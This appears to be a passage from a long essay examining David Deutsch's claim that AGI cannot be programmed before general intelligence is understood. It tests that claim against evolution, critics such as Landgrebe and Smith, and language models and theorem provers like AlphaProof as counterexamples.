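Deutsch has a related objection to Bayesian updating, the standard method for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. It can choose among the guesses someone already has, but it cannot supply a new one. Suppose that a detective gives the butler and the cook a probability of 0.45 each and keeps back 0.10 for hypotheses nobody has thought of, a precaution that one LessWrong commenter credited to the physicist E. T. Jaynes. A fingerprint then turns up that had a 0.01 chance of appearing if either suspect was guilty and a 0.5 chance if someone else was. The probability of "someone else" becomes

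(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.85

The detective has usefully learned that the list of suspects is probably incomplete. But the calculation does not provide a name, and Deutsch regards coming up with one as the creative part.

Most guesses are bad, so people also need a way to criticise them, and testing is not enough. *Book Review: The Beginning of Infinity*, a blogger's summary of the book, repeats Deutsch's example of the theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. Anyone could test this theory, but nobody should bother, because it doesn't explain how grass would cure a cold, and its details are arbitrary, since the dose could just as well be two kilograms. For Deutsch, a good explanation accounts for what it is meant to explain and is hard to vary, meaning that changing any of its details would spoil it.

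In his best-known illustration, Deutsch compares two explanations of winter. In the Greek myth, the grieving goddess Demeter makes the earth cold each year while her daughter Persephone is away in the underworld. A storyteller could swap Demeter for another god, or her grief for anger, and the myth would still account for winter. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere gets weaker sunlight for part of the year. This also entails that Australia has summer when Greece has winter, and no change to the tilt could give both countries winter at the same time.

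People can use this standard, but it would be difficult to turn into a score, and Deutsch gives no formula. One might try counting how many variants of an explanation still fit the facts, but deciding what counts as a variant already takes a good grasp of the explanation. Deutsch also does not think that Popper's philosophy is itself a recipe for an AGI. In the Oxford Martin School version of his essay, he writes that without that philosophy nobody can even begin to guess what such a program must do, but that getting rid of the misconceptions "will not, by itself, provide the answer". Nobody knows how people come up with their conjectures.

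### The program that explains dark matter

Deutsch gives his best reason for treating explanation as a special case in the full Aeon essay. His argument starts with the temperature converter, whose correct outputs a customer can list in advance. For whole degrees from 0 to 100, the list has 101 lines. The programmers can then use any method, including a table, and the customer can check the result without looking inside the program.

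Now suppose the customer wants a program to explain dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer partly because the outer stars of galaxies move too fast for the gravity of the visible matter to hold them. The explanation must be new and good enough for a physics journal. The customer could try to list the acceptable explanations, as with the temperatures, but would have to create them first, so none would be new. The programmers could make the discovery themselves and hide it in the code, but then the program would not have made it. Only an algorithm that can create explanations would do, and the customer was hoping the programmers would know how to write one. Deutsch thinks the same is true of any AGI program.

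Deutsch is right that nobody can specify new explanations by listing them, but a person can also specify an output by giving a test for it. For example, someone can ask a program for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 without knowing the answer. If the program returns 83 and 97, a single multiplication shows that it has succeeded. A proof checker likewise provides a test for proofs that nobody has yet found.

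The LessWrong commenter who wanted to generate hypotheses at random thought explanations of dark matter could be tested, because a computer can compare a theory with existing data without a human judge. This test would rule out many bad theories, but not enough of them. A theorist who is free to put invisible matter wherever it is needed can match the movements of almost any galaxy, because such a theory is easy to vary.

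The dark matter argument therefore depends on a further claim, that no machine could apply an adequate test for explanations. Deutsch makes a claim of this sort in 2019, when he writes that an AGI has "no fixed, testable criterion for what shall be a successful output". A chess program, by contrast, has a fixed goal, and he says that every improvement in chess programs since Turing designed one in 1948 has come from confining them more narrowly to moves likely to lead to that goal. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also decide mid-game to play for the most interesting position, or invent a different game. Its objectives would be ideas like any others, which it could criticise and replace. Deutsch also follows Popper in holding that there is no criterion of truth, or even of probable truth. So he concludes that programmers who want an AGI must give up defining a testable objective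 and training a program to meet it.

This conclusion doesn't follow from an AGI's freedom to choose its goals. The standard that shapes a thinker can differ from the standards the thinker uses. Natural selection applied a fixed standard, favouring whatever genes left the most copies, yet it produced people who take vows of celibacy. A training process with a fixed score might likewise produce a program whose own aims were not fixed. Deutsch has a better case against the narrower practice of letting rewards and punishments continue to dominate an AGI's decisions while it is thinking.

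Deutsch also argues against training on the grounds that recognising a finished AGI does not help anyone build one. He agrees with Turing that we will know an AGI when we see one, but he considers a huge internet project in which an AI converses with human judges and gradually improves. He argues that this would work only if programs that kept the judges guessing for longer were closer to being people, and that there is no reason to expect that. His later willingness to be convinced by a machine that solved quantum gravity is consistent with this argument, because a test that only a finished AGI can pass does not guide anyone still building one.

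Partial feedback can make a search much shorter. If a lock has six wheels with ten digits each, there are a million combinations, and a thief who learns only whether the lock has opened will need about 500,000 attempts on average. If each wheel clicks at its right digit, the thief needs at most sixty. A LessWrong commenter argued that partial feedback could be enough in a search for intelligence, and gave the example of a program that predicts whether other programs will ever stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case, but some mistakes are easy to catch. If a program is predicted to run forever and stops after a thousand steps, the prediction was wrong. A search could therefore favour predictors that make fewer such mistakes.

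The commenter was right that partial information can guide a search. Neither side had much evidence at the time about whether there is enough of it to guide a search to good explanations. Deutsch's example shows only that one possible signal, how long a program can fool people, may be misleading.

### From the slogan to premise 1

None of this shows that programming a task always requires understanding it. Deutsch's maxim, "If you can't program it, you haven't understood it", means that anyone who understands a task can program it, but readers often take it to mean the converse. In the book he offers the maxim as a test for people who say they have explained consciousness or some other computational task.

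On his website, Deutsch words the maxim more strongly: "If you haven't programmed it, you haven't understood it." Taken literally, this version and premise 1 together imply that nobody could ever program an ability, because understanding it and programming it would each have to come first. He presumably means only that a working program is the best proof of understanding. But the stronger wording shows that the maxim is far from a statement of what programmers need to know before they begin.

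In a conversation titled *If you can't program it, you haven't understood it* on the investor Naval Ravikant's website, Brett Hall, who makes a podcast about Deutsch's ideas, quotes that maxim and concludes in the same sentence that nobody can program an AGI "because we don't understand this idea of general intelligence". The maxim doesn't justify the "because", which assumes that we can't program an ability without understanding it. Suppose that anyone who has the key can open a certain door. If nobody can open it, then nobody has the key, but the key may not be the only way in, since somebody might climb through a window.

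Hall's sentence can be read more charitably as abduction, which means proposing a hypothesis because it would explain a surprising fact. If a door has stayed shut for sixty years although many people wanted to get in, a natural explanation is that nobody has the key. Deutsch argues the same way. Universality shows that an AGI is possible, researchers have failed for decades to build one, and he thinks slow computers are not to blame. He concludes that the best explanation is that nobody knows what program to write. This reasoning does not need premise 1 to be a universal law.

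Deutsch's argument depends on the field having failed to make progress, and his explanation of that failure has to be better than the alternatives. One LessWrong commenter said there had been progress and mentioned probabilistic graphical models, which represent how uncertain quantities depend on one another. The commenter agreed that much was missing but expected engineers to supply it by finding faster and better ways to search and learn. Deutsch's hypothesis that the missing idea is philosophical is also rather easy to vary, which is a weakness by his own standard, because a missing idea in engineering or neuroscience would explain the failure equally well. In its favour, he names particular mistakes, such as inductivism and the behaviourist view of a mind as something that turns rewards and punishments into behaviour.

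Deutsch also offers some direct support for premise 1. Turing hoped to get the ability before anyone had explained it, and Deutsch replies in the book that people very rarely find practical solutions to fundamental problems without any explanation of why they work. In the Aeon essay, in a sentence quoted in the blog post *Aeon Magazine: "Creative blocks"* (2014), he wrote that hoping to build an AGI before anyone knows how one would work is "like expecting skyscrapers to learn to fly". This is fair criticism of people who only want bigger computers, but as a generalisation about technology it has exceptions. Edward Jenner vaccinated people against smallpox in 1796, about a century before the discovery of viruses, and surgeons were using ether in the 1840s with very little idea of how it worked. Deutsch may still be right that such cases are very rare, but that would only make Turing's hope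 unlikely to succeed, not impossible.

### Evolution as a counterexample

The claims Deutsch wanted to test with his maxim included the philosopher Daniel Dennett's explanation of consciousness. Dennett was also a leading defender of the idea that abilities can come before understanding, and he traced it to Charles Darwin.

In 1868 Robert Beverley, a critic of Darwin, complained that natural selection made "Absolute Ignorance" the designer of living things. He wrote that if Darwin was right, one could make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. Beverley thought this was absurd, but Dennett thought it was an excellent summary of Darwin's discovery. Dennett's *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) treats natural selection as an algorithm, a procedure whose steps need no intelligence to carry out. Birds eat the moths they can see, the moths they miss have offspring, and after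 many generations the moths match the bark of the trees, although neither the birds nor the moths know anything about camouflage. In later work Dennett called this "competence without comprehension" and compared it to Turing's machines, which can do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is.

Deutsch accepts that evolution eventually produced people, who do create explanations. He compares creative thought to evolution, with conjectures in place of mutations and criticism in place of selection. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* he calls the evolution of our ancestors the only known case of thought beginning anywhere in the universe. So he agrees that explainers can arise without anyone understanding how, but he doubts that programmers have found a way to make use of this.

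His main reason concerns evolutionary algorithms, programs that imitate natural selection. In the book he describes a graduate student who wants to build a walking robot. The student designs the legs, motors and sensors, then breaks walking down into smaller problems and writes a subroutine for each, such as one for veering at any angle. Together, the subroutines form a language well suited to giving instructions about walking. The student then runs an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many random variations of a simple first program in simulation, scores them on tests the student has chosen, keeps the best and repeats this thousands of times. The robot ends up walking well, but Deutsch suspects that the knowledge came from the student, who put it into the body, the language and the tests.

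He notes that such projects always seem to stop improving once they reach their goal, as one would expect if the student's knowledge had run out. He admits that this isn't conclusive, because biological evolution gets stuck too, so he proposes an experiment without the student. The experimenter takes a robot that already walks and is used for some other purpose, replaces its program with random numbers, and uses the sort of errors that happen in its processor as mutations. The experimenter can run as many simulations as they like. Deutsch says that if the robot ever walks better than it did with its original program, he is mistaken.

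The experiment would be a severe test of whether blind variation can do everything, but critics of premise 1 don't need to claim that it can. They can accept that the programmer contributes a good deal, as long as the programmer doesn't understand the ability. Samuel, for example, chose the features for his checkers program but did not know the weights that let it beat him.

Deutsch has an answer in his discussion of muscles. Exercise makes a muscle stronger, but it doesn't create the knowledge of how to build a stronger muscle, because the genes already contain instructions for every strength the muscle can reach. He would presumably say the same of Samuel's weights. But one could make a similar argument about evolution. The genetic code has hardly changed for billions of years, and in that sense the genomes of dinosaurs and humans were already possible in it when there were only bacteria.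 Deutsch still counts evolution as a creator of knowledge, and he acknowledges that nobody knows why the code can express so much. Until somebody does, it is hard to distinguish between a search that only selects from what a language can express and one that creates something new.

Hall goes further and applies the maxim to natural selection. He concludes that biologists don't fully understand it either, since nobody has programmed artificial creatures that keep evolving towards greater complexity. This is at least consistent, but if nobody fully understands natural selection, then it works without anyone having to understand it.

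Deutsch's other objection to evolving an AGI is his point about the Turing test, that a judge of thinking must itself be able to think. This is a problem for anyone who plans to select programs for how well they think. Natural selection did not work this way. A LessWrong commenter observed that it produced creatures that can pass the Turing test without selecting for that ability. The commenter suggested that programmers might start with complex games such as Go and poker, or with simulations of hunting and social manoeuvring, in the hope that intelligence would be useful in them.

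Deutsch's own account of human origins makes this suggestion more plausible. In 2019 he argued that our ancestors evolved creativity because they needed it to copy one another, not because inventions helped them, since they invented almost nothing for hundreds of thousands of years. To imitate someone cutting a groove in a piece of wood and gathering kindling to put in it, a learner has to guess what the person is trying to do, and Deutsch regards such a guess as an explanation. He says the same of learning a language. If he is right, the ability to create explanations arose in creatures that evolution had selected for faithful imitation. A critic can reply that a judge that rewards only imitation might therefore be enough to produce explainers. Deutsch would point out that apes copy useful behaviour without knowing what it is for, so imitation can occur without explanation.

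Deutsch objects on moral grounds to letting an AGI evolve from a population of ape-like AIs in a virtual world. If the experiment succeeded, he writes, it would be "the most immoral in history", because nobody knows how to get that result without vast suffering, or how to prevent the new people from getting stuck in a culture that suppresses all innovation. This may be a very good reason not to try, but it is no reason to think the attempt would fail, and he does not call it impossible.

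### Chimpanzees, aeroplanes and learning algorithms

Deutsch thinks the missing idea may be small. He argues that because humans can create explanations and apes cannot, the information for how to do it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. Geneticists have counted about 35 million places where a single letter differs. At two bits a letter, that is less than nine megabytes, and many of the differences probably have no effect. Deutsch concludes that a single idea might stand between us and AGI, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever".

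A LessWrong commenter found a gap in this argument. Suppose that intelligence requires four things, A, B, C and D, and that chimpanzees have the first three. Then the species differ only in D, but a machine with D alone would not be intelligent, and nobody had yet built a machine with everything a chimpanzee has. The small difference in DNA shows how little one would have to change in a chimpanzee, but programmers don't have a chimpanzee to start from. Other commenters wondered how much of the difference between the species comes from culture, which isn't in the DNA.

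If Deutsch is right that the step is small, his case that creativity must be understood first is a little weaker. A blind search is more likely to find a small change than a large one, and evolution made this one within the six or seven million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research, also rejects evolution as a guide to building AGI, though he does not share Deutsch's philosophy. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he argued that people will probably not create AGI by running a blind search and then trying to understand what it produces. He distinguishes an outer algorithm, which does the searching, from the inner algorithm it finds. In the analogy he rejects, natural selection is the outer algorithm and the brain is the inner one, and the outer algorithm does nearly all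 the design work.

He appeals first to the history of engineering. Inventors who wanted to fly studied birds, worked on the principles of flight, and tested and altered their designs, rather than breeding generations of random flying machines and keeping the best. He expects work on intelligence to involve the same mixture of theory and trial and error. He also points out that people invented every well-known learning algorithm, and that automatic searches have mostly adjusted only a few settings.

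He thinks this is because automatic design is best for programs that are quick to run but very complicated. For example, a computer can run a truck-recognition program thousands of times a second, but nobody could write down all the information about the shapes and colours of trucks that the program needs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, may need weeks on a supercomputer, so a search can't try millions of them, but they rest on a few fairly simple principles that people can work out.

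So Byrnes prefers a comparison in which the human genome corresponds to the code that programmers write, a person's lifetime of learning to training, and the way an adult thinks to the trained program. Evolution corresponds to the programmers themselves. This partly supports Deutsch, since Byrnes expects people to design the essential part of an AGI and to know how it works. But they would understand how the machine learns, and might still not understand how it reasons once it has learned. Byrnes sees nothing about reasoning that would prevent a machine from learning it. In 2021 he thought the necessary learning algorithm had yet to be invented, and he expected engineers to find it in the usual way, with some theory and a lot of testing.

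## 2017 to 2026: machines that use language without an agreed theory of language

When Chomsky complained in 2011 that statistical programs had mostly failed, he could have cited their prose as evidence. That year one of the best neural networks produced text such as "The wild pasteured with consistent street forests", and its makers considered the network a surprisingly good language model. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) use this example in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* to show how far the field has come. Programs now write fluent, grammatical English at almost any length, and the two linguists say the change surprised virtually everyone who worked on it.

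### Learning from the next token

Before training starts, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, "bookshelf" is three tokens: "books", "he" and "lf". The network takes the tokens so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Futrell (2026) illustrates this in lecture slides with Chomsky's old example. After "Colorless green ideas", the next token might be "sleep" with a probability of 0.3, "are" with 0.2, "live" with 0.1 or "suddenly" with 0.05.

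The training program then looks up which token really came next. If the network gave that token a probability of p, the loss in bits is

−log₂ p

A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1/4 gives a loss of 2 bits. If the text continues with "sleep", the loss is 1.7 bits, whereas "suddenly" would have given a loss of 4.3 bits. Gradient descent reduces the average loss over an enormous amount of text. Multiplying the probabilities along a sentence corresponds to adding their logarithms, so the losses add up to minus the logarithm of the sentence's probability. IBM's group had judged its models in much the same way.

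The main change was the network. IBM's trigram model used only the two preceding words to predict each word. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a type of neural network in which each prediction can draw on thousands of earlier tokens. During training, the network learns to calculate how much weight to give each of them.

The network is scored on the probability it gives to each word that comes next in the text. Suppose that in the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the network gives "are" and "is" a probability of 0.1 each after "cabinet", so the loss on "are" is 3.3 bits. If training moves the probability of "is" to "are", the loss falls to 2.3 bits. The network's score improves when it learns the agreement between subject and verb, although nobody has given it a definition of a subject. Learning anything else that helps to predict the text also improves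 the score, including the spelling of "cabinet" and the name of Peru's capital.

A language model can give a grammatical sentence a lower probability than an ungrammatical one. According to Futrell and Mahowald, GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹, but gives "The ancient crustaceans expired" only 2⁻⁵⁵, because its words are rarer. Researchers therefore compare the probabilities of two verbs in the same position. In sentences like the one about the keys, GPT-2 gave the correct verb the higher probability whenever the subject was plural, and 79 per cent of the time when it was singular. People get about 85 per cent of such sentences right.

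Kabir Ahuja and colleagues set a harder test in 2025. They trained networks on English-like text in which the subject was always next to its verb. Such text is equally consistent with a rule that the verb agrees with its subject and a rule that it agrees with the most recent noun. The researchers then tested the networks on "The key to the cabinets is on the table" and the same sentence with "are". The networks favoured "is", as people do, even though no training sentence had separated a subject from its verb.

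Results like these count against some firm predictions. As late as 2015, Chomsky and several colleagues argued that statistical methods could not distinguish "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from the ungrammatical "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" unless someone built in the necessary formal structure. Neural networks have since done well on many tests of this kind, though linguists dispute how far this ability extends.

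### What linguists still dispute

The builders of these machines had no complete theory of human language to work from. Futrell and Mahowald write that "no one has such a theory", and linguists disagree about some basic matters.

One disagreement is about what a child brings to learning a language. The sentences a child hears fit many different grammars, yet children in the same community learn much the same one. Chomsky and his followers infer that people are born with a universal grammar, a set of constraints specific to language that rules out most of the alternatives. Others think that more general ways of learning may be enough.

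Linguists also disagree about what an adult speaker has learned. In the generative tradition, which Chomsky founded, speakers have learned a system of rules that apply to structured symbols. In usage-based theories, speakers build up patterns from the language they encounter, and apparent rules emerge from those patterns. In the 1980s the two sides argued about the English past tense, after David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small neural network to turn verbs like "walk" into "walked". Researchers even disagree about whether people process sounds, grammar and meaning separately or together.

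Generative theory shaped the design of programming languages but was of little use to the builders of language models. Other linguists did help. Zellig Harris worked out in the 1950s how to find the boundaries between parts of words from statistics alone, and Jeffrey Elman, who had a doctorate in linguistics, designed an influential early network for processing sequences. A defender of premise 1 could fairly cite both, though they contributed ways to find structure in text automatically that did not depend on knowing how speakers do it. When researchers did build grammatical trees into neural networks, the networks learned a little more from the same amount of text but still needed far more text than a child does.

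### The argument that no model was possible

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argued in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) that no program can master human dialogue, because computers can only carry out mathematical models and human dialogue has no such model. Their argument is close to premise 1, but it requires a mathematical model where premise 1 requires understanding, and they quoted Lovelace in support. They expected machine learning to fail too, because conversation varies as much as human culture, so nobody could collect enough examples, and because speakers leave much of what they mean unsaid.

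Landgrebe and Smith developed the argument in a book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, published in August 2022. University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022) quotes Smith as saying that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of the calculus. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after the book came out. Its training used an enormous amount of computing, but it found the slopes with ordinary calculus. The trained network is a formula, and so it is also a mathematical model in the plainest sense. Landgrebe and Smith were right that nobody could write such a formula by hand, but they badly underestimated how much a network could learn from examples.

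Landgrebe and Smith (2025) keep their core argument in the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, along with a chapter called "Why machines will not master human language". In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) concede that language models are partial models of a complex system and produce mostly correct syntax, but they deny that anyone could model everything a person does in an open-ended world.

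Their reason is that human behaviour is non-ergodic. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. They borrow an example of one that isn't, a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over many players, the money grows by 5 per cent a round:

(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05

But a single player who keeps going loses about 5 per cent a round:

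√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95

In the same way, they argue, samples of past behaviour cannot prepare a program for situations that the past did not contain.

The gamble is easy to model, though. Anyone who watches a few dozen rounds can work out the two multipliers and the rough odds. Landgrebe and Smith answer that real complex systems lack the regularity of this simple example, but then non-ergodicity alone does not show that a system cannot be modelled. Their argument also depends on whether language is regular enough for a program to learn, and the fluent programs are strong evidence that it is.

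Landgrebe and Smith distrust that evidence because test questions often leak into training text. They cite OpenAI's audit of 138 problems from a well-known programming test, which found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them and signs that models had seen some of the answers. This is a good reason to doubt a particular score, but people can judge whether a machine can hold a conversation without a test score. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a reply to 25 commentaries on their article, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) point out that people now have long, coherent conversations with the best models. In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) urges researchers to accept the fact stated in his title.

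Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, compared a machine's partial emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, which only partially emulates the weather. The comparison works less well for language, because a program that gives an apt answer to a question has answered it, while a forecast of rain doesn't produce rain.

### Fluent, but without the human ability?

In 2023, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in the New York Times that large language models "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". An impossible language is one that no child could acquire in the normal way. Many linguists think that rules based on counting words make a language impossible, because human grammars work with phrases. If a machine learns such a language as easily as English, the argument goes, its fluency in English is not the human ability, even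 if it makes no mistakes. Some critics compare neural networks to the epicycles of ancient astronomy, circles upon circles that could fit any path in the sky and so did not explain any of them.

Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, drew the opposite conclusion in the same year, arguing that the models refute Chomsky's approach to language. Futrell and Mahowald place him among those who think traditional theories of linguistic structure were useless, or worse, for building machines that use language.

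Futrell and Mahowald take a middle position. They do not think language models replace linguistic theory, but they reject the inference that a program trained on strings of words can represent only strings of words. Children learn from sounds, and nobody concludes that children know only about sounds. They also object to some of the tests. One group of critics told models to suppose that "glart" can mean a group of aliens or the act of pleasing, then asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, were not sure how to answer. When they put the question to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, it gave the answer the critics had wanted and added a sensible caveat about verbs of pleasing in other languages.

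It is harder to say whether the machines use language by anything like the human mechanism. Philip Resnik, one of the commentators, imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything people have written, and asks why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours. He notes that sharks and dolphins both find prey, but sharks do it by sensing electric fields and dolphins by echoes. Futrell and Mahowald expect more convergence, because a problem that imposes many constraints at once probably has few solutions. This disagreement makes little difference to premise 1. If Resnik is right, the counterexample is cleaner, because the builders made a fluent machine without knowing the human mechanism or reproducing it by accident.

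### Training on impossible languages

In 2023 there was very little experimental evidence for Chomsky's claim, so Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested it. They altered English text in various ways and trained small GPT-2 networks from scratch on each version, with five training runs for each. In some versions they shuffled the tokens of every sentence, either at random or by a fixed scheme. In others they reversed all or part of the sentence. In the subtlest, they moved the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural. If P is the plural marker, the version closest to English has

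They clean P his very messy bookshelf

and the counting version puts the marker four words after the verb:

They clean his very messy bookshelf P

The researchers used perplexity to measure how well each network predicted 10,000 new sentences in its own language. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average loss in bits. A perplexity of 8 means that the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

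Unaltered English had lower perplexity than any of the shuffled versions throughout training, and random shuffling had the highest. For the counting languages the overall differences were tiny, so the researchers also measured the loss on the markers alone. It was lowest when the marker came straight after the verb. The networks also learned to count, but less well. Kallini and colleagues suspect the reason is that transformers, like people, do better when words that help to predict one another are close together, a property known as information locality. *Language Re-generation* (2026) cites work from 2025 that also found information locality to be the main reason some languages are easier for the networks to learn.

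The critics Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell were not persuaded. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), they argue that the networks are not adequate models of human learning if they can learn even some impossible languages. Futrell and Mahowald reply that people may not meet this standard either. In a 2003 experiment, people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as accurately and quickly as real Italian.

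Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, posed a more serious challenge. They trained GPT-2 networks on Wikipedia text in nine languages and on six altered versions of each, which gave 54 comparisons. The real language was easier to learn in only 28 of them, about what chance would produce (p = 0.892). In seven of the nine languages, the networks learned normal sentences no more easily than completely reversed ones. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that they divided the text into tokens differently from Kallini and colleagues and changed some training settings, and that larger models might behave differently. But they argue, reasonably, that if such details can reverse the result, ease of learning is a poor guide to which languages are humanly possible.

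Other results fall in between. Xiulin Yang and colleagues, in *Anything Goes?* (2025), tested models on several languages and found some human-like biases, but not a full match. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026) uses a method from psychology in which people learn a miniature language that fits more than one rule, and the experimenter checks which rule they extend to new cases. The models' preferences resembled people's.

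The experiments therefore do not settle how closely these networks resemble human learners. They also do not cast doubt on the fluency of large models in real languages, and that fluency is enough for a counterexample to premise 1.

### A child's share of words

Children also learn from far fewer words than language models do. Developers typically train current models on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). Since 2023 the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train models on amounts closer to a child's. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) set a limit of 100 million words in one track, a ten-thousandth of a trillion, and 10 million in another. They also added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

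According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the rules let a program go through its text ten times and use as much computing as its makers like. The network that came first on language tasks in the 10-million-word track in 2025 learned by filling in hidden words, and the method of hiding them changed during training.

Networks can learn a good deal of grammar from small amounts of text. Kallini and colleagues trained networks on BabyLM's text, and the networks learned where English puts its verb markers. But Futrell and Mahowald accept that neural networks do not yet learn linguistic structure from the amount and kind of language that a child gets. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites experiments in English, French and German in which training on the sort of speech that adults address to children did not consistently improve the learning of grammar. Children have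 other advantages over networks, such as seeing what people are talking about, but nobody has shown which of them explains the difference in learning.

### Deutsch's claim about children

The gap matters for Deutsch, who wrote in 2019 that people learn language, too, by creative conjecture and criticism. He inferred that even prehistoric children must have been full of creative ideas and critical thought, since otherwise they could not have learned to speak. Machines that learned to use language give a reason to doubt this inference, and he can respond in two ways.

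He could accept that language models have some of this creativity. Training is a little like conjecture and criticism, since the network predicts text and its parameters are adjusted according to how far off the prediction was. But he would then have to concede that engineers had produced some creativity by defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it, which is the technique he says they will have to drop. They would also have done it without understanding creativity, so premise 1 would fail even when restricted to the ability he cares about most. And because he calls every entity that thinks a person, he might have to count the models as people.

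Or he could say that the models have no creativity. In that case a learner can acquire language without it, and he was wrong to infer that children must be creative from the fact that they learn to speak. He gives up less this way. He can still say that children learn creatively, and that they need to because they hear so little, while a machine with trillions of words does not. He can also keep his claim that explanation is a special case. But he would need a further reason to move from "people do this by creative thought" to "only creative thought can do this". He makes a similar move about explanatory knowledge when he says that every thinking entity, human or artificial, must create it in fundamentally the same way.

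He might try to avoid the choice by denying that the models use language at all, since he counts extracting meaning from what people say as part of what children learn. He would then need a test of meaning that today's models fail and ordinary speakers pass.

The answer that concedes less also fits the training text, which records a great deal of thinking that people had already done. The text explains many times why winter comes, for example, so a network can reduce its loss by reproducing the explanation, whether or not it could have come up with one. Fluency is a real counterexample to premise 1, because the builders of language models didn't need an account of how people acquire and use language. They did, however, need billions of pages written by people who had the ability. No such text exists for an explanation that nobody has thought of yet, so there is no next token to check a guess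 against.

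## 2020 to 2026: machines that prove theorems without an account of how mathematicians think

A proof checker can test a proof as soon as a program proposes it, even if nobody has found that proof before and it is therefore in no training text. Since 2020, this kind of checking has helped machines prove theorems that no person had proved. The people who built these machines, like the builders of language models, had no account of how people prove theorems.

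In April 2022 Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 1998, announced a project to work out how people find proofs and to program what he learned. Other researchers were already training neural networks to propose steps and letting a proof checker reject the invalid ones. In 2020 Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI had trained a language model called GPT-f on proofs written for the checker Metamath. It proved about 56 per cent of the theorems they had held back for testing, and the maintainers of Metamath's library adopted some of its proofs because they were shorter than the existing ones.

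### Gowers and the rabbits

Gowers asked how mathematicians regularly find proofs that run to many pages, when no program can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof, and even a short proof is one of an astronomical number of possible strings of symbols. They must be doing something far better than blind search. Gowers wanted to write down their methods explicitly, much as the builders of the Logic Theorist had done with their rules of thumb, and he mostly left machine learning to others.

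He also asked for more than correctness. His programs were not supposed to pull rabbits out of hats, that is, to take steps that work but that nobody would have thought of trying. Suppose the task is to prove that for any three numbers

a² + b² + c² ≥ ab + bc + ca

One proof that a² + b² + c² ≥ ab + bc + ca starts with half of (a − b)² + (b − c)² + (c − a)². This expands to the left side minus the right side, and a sum of squares can't be negative, so the inequality holds. A proof checker would accept this, but a student may wonder where the squares came from. Someone who tries a few numbers first will notice that the two sides are equal when a, b and c are equal. That suggests looking for an expression that is zero in exactly that case, and the squares of the differences are an obvious candidate. Gowers wanted programs that find proofs in this way and can give a reason for each step.

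He and Mohan Ganesalingam had already written a program that solved routine exercises, mostly about abstract notions of distance, and wrote up its solutions in prose that was hard to distinguish from a person's. The new group built tools in Lean. One takes a proof of a particular case and works out which facts about the case the proof used. It can turn a proof that the square root of one particular prime is irrational into a proof for every prime. By 2025, though, the group had not published a program that could compete with trained systems on hard problems.

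That is only weak evidence against Gowers's approach, because his group was small and was asking how mathematicians think, a question that building a trained prover doesn't answer. It matters more for premise 1 that trained provers proved the hard theorems without an answer to that question.

### How AlphaProof works

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the best-documented trained system. DeepMind announced AlphaProof's first results in July 2024 and published a full description in *Nature* in November 2025.

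AlphaProof needs problems that Lean can read. A Lean version of "the sum of two even numbers is even" declares two whole numbers m and n, assumes that each is even, and gives "m + n is even" as the goal. Few problems existed in this form, so DeepMind trained a language model to translate problems from ordinary language. The model produced many versions of each problem, turning about a million problems into about 80 million Lean statements. Some translations were wrong, but this did little harm in training because a mistranslation was usually still a mathematical statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove.

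A neural network with about three billion adjustable numbers proposes the steps. It learned first from a lot of code and mathematical text, and then from about 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, it might propose using the definition of "even", which turns the assumptions into m = a + a and n = b + b. Then it might propose a + b as half of m + n, leaving only a little arithmetic. Lean carries out each step and returns either what remains to be proved or an error message.

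Most attempts take wrong turns, so the program keeps a tree of what it has tried. The network estimates how many more steps each unfinished branch will need, and the search spends most of its time on the promising ones. Some steps split the goal, for example into one case where n is even and another where it is odd. A proof must cover both cases, so the program values such a step according to the harder one.

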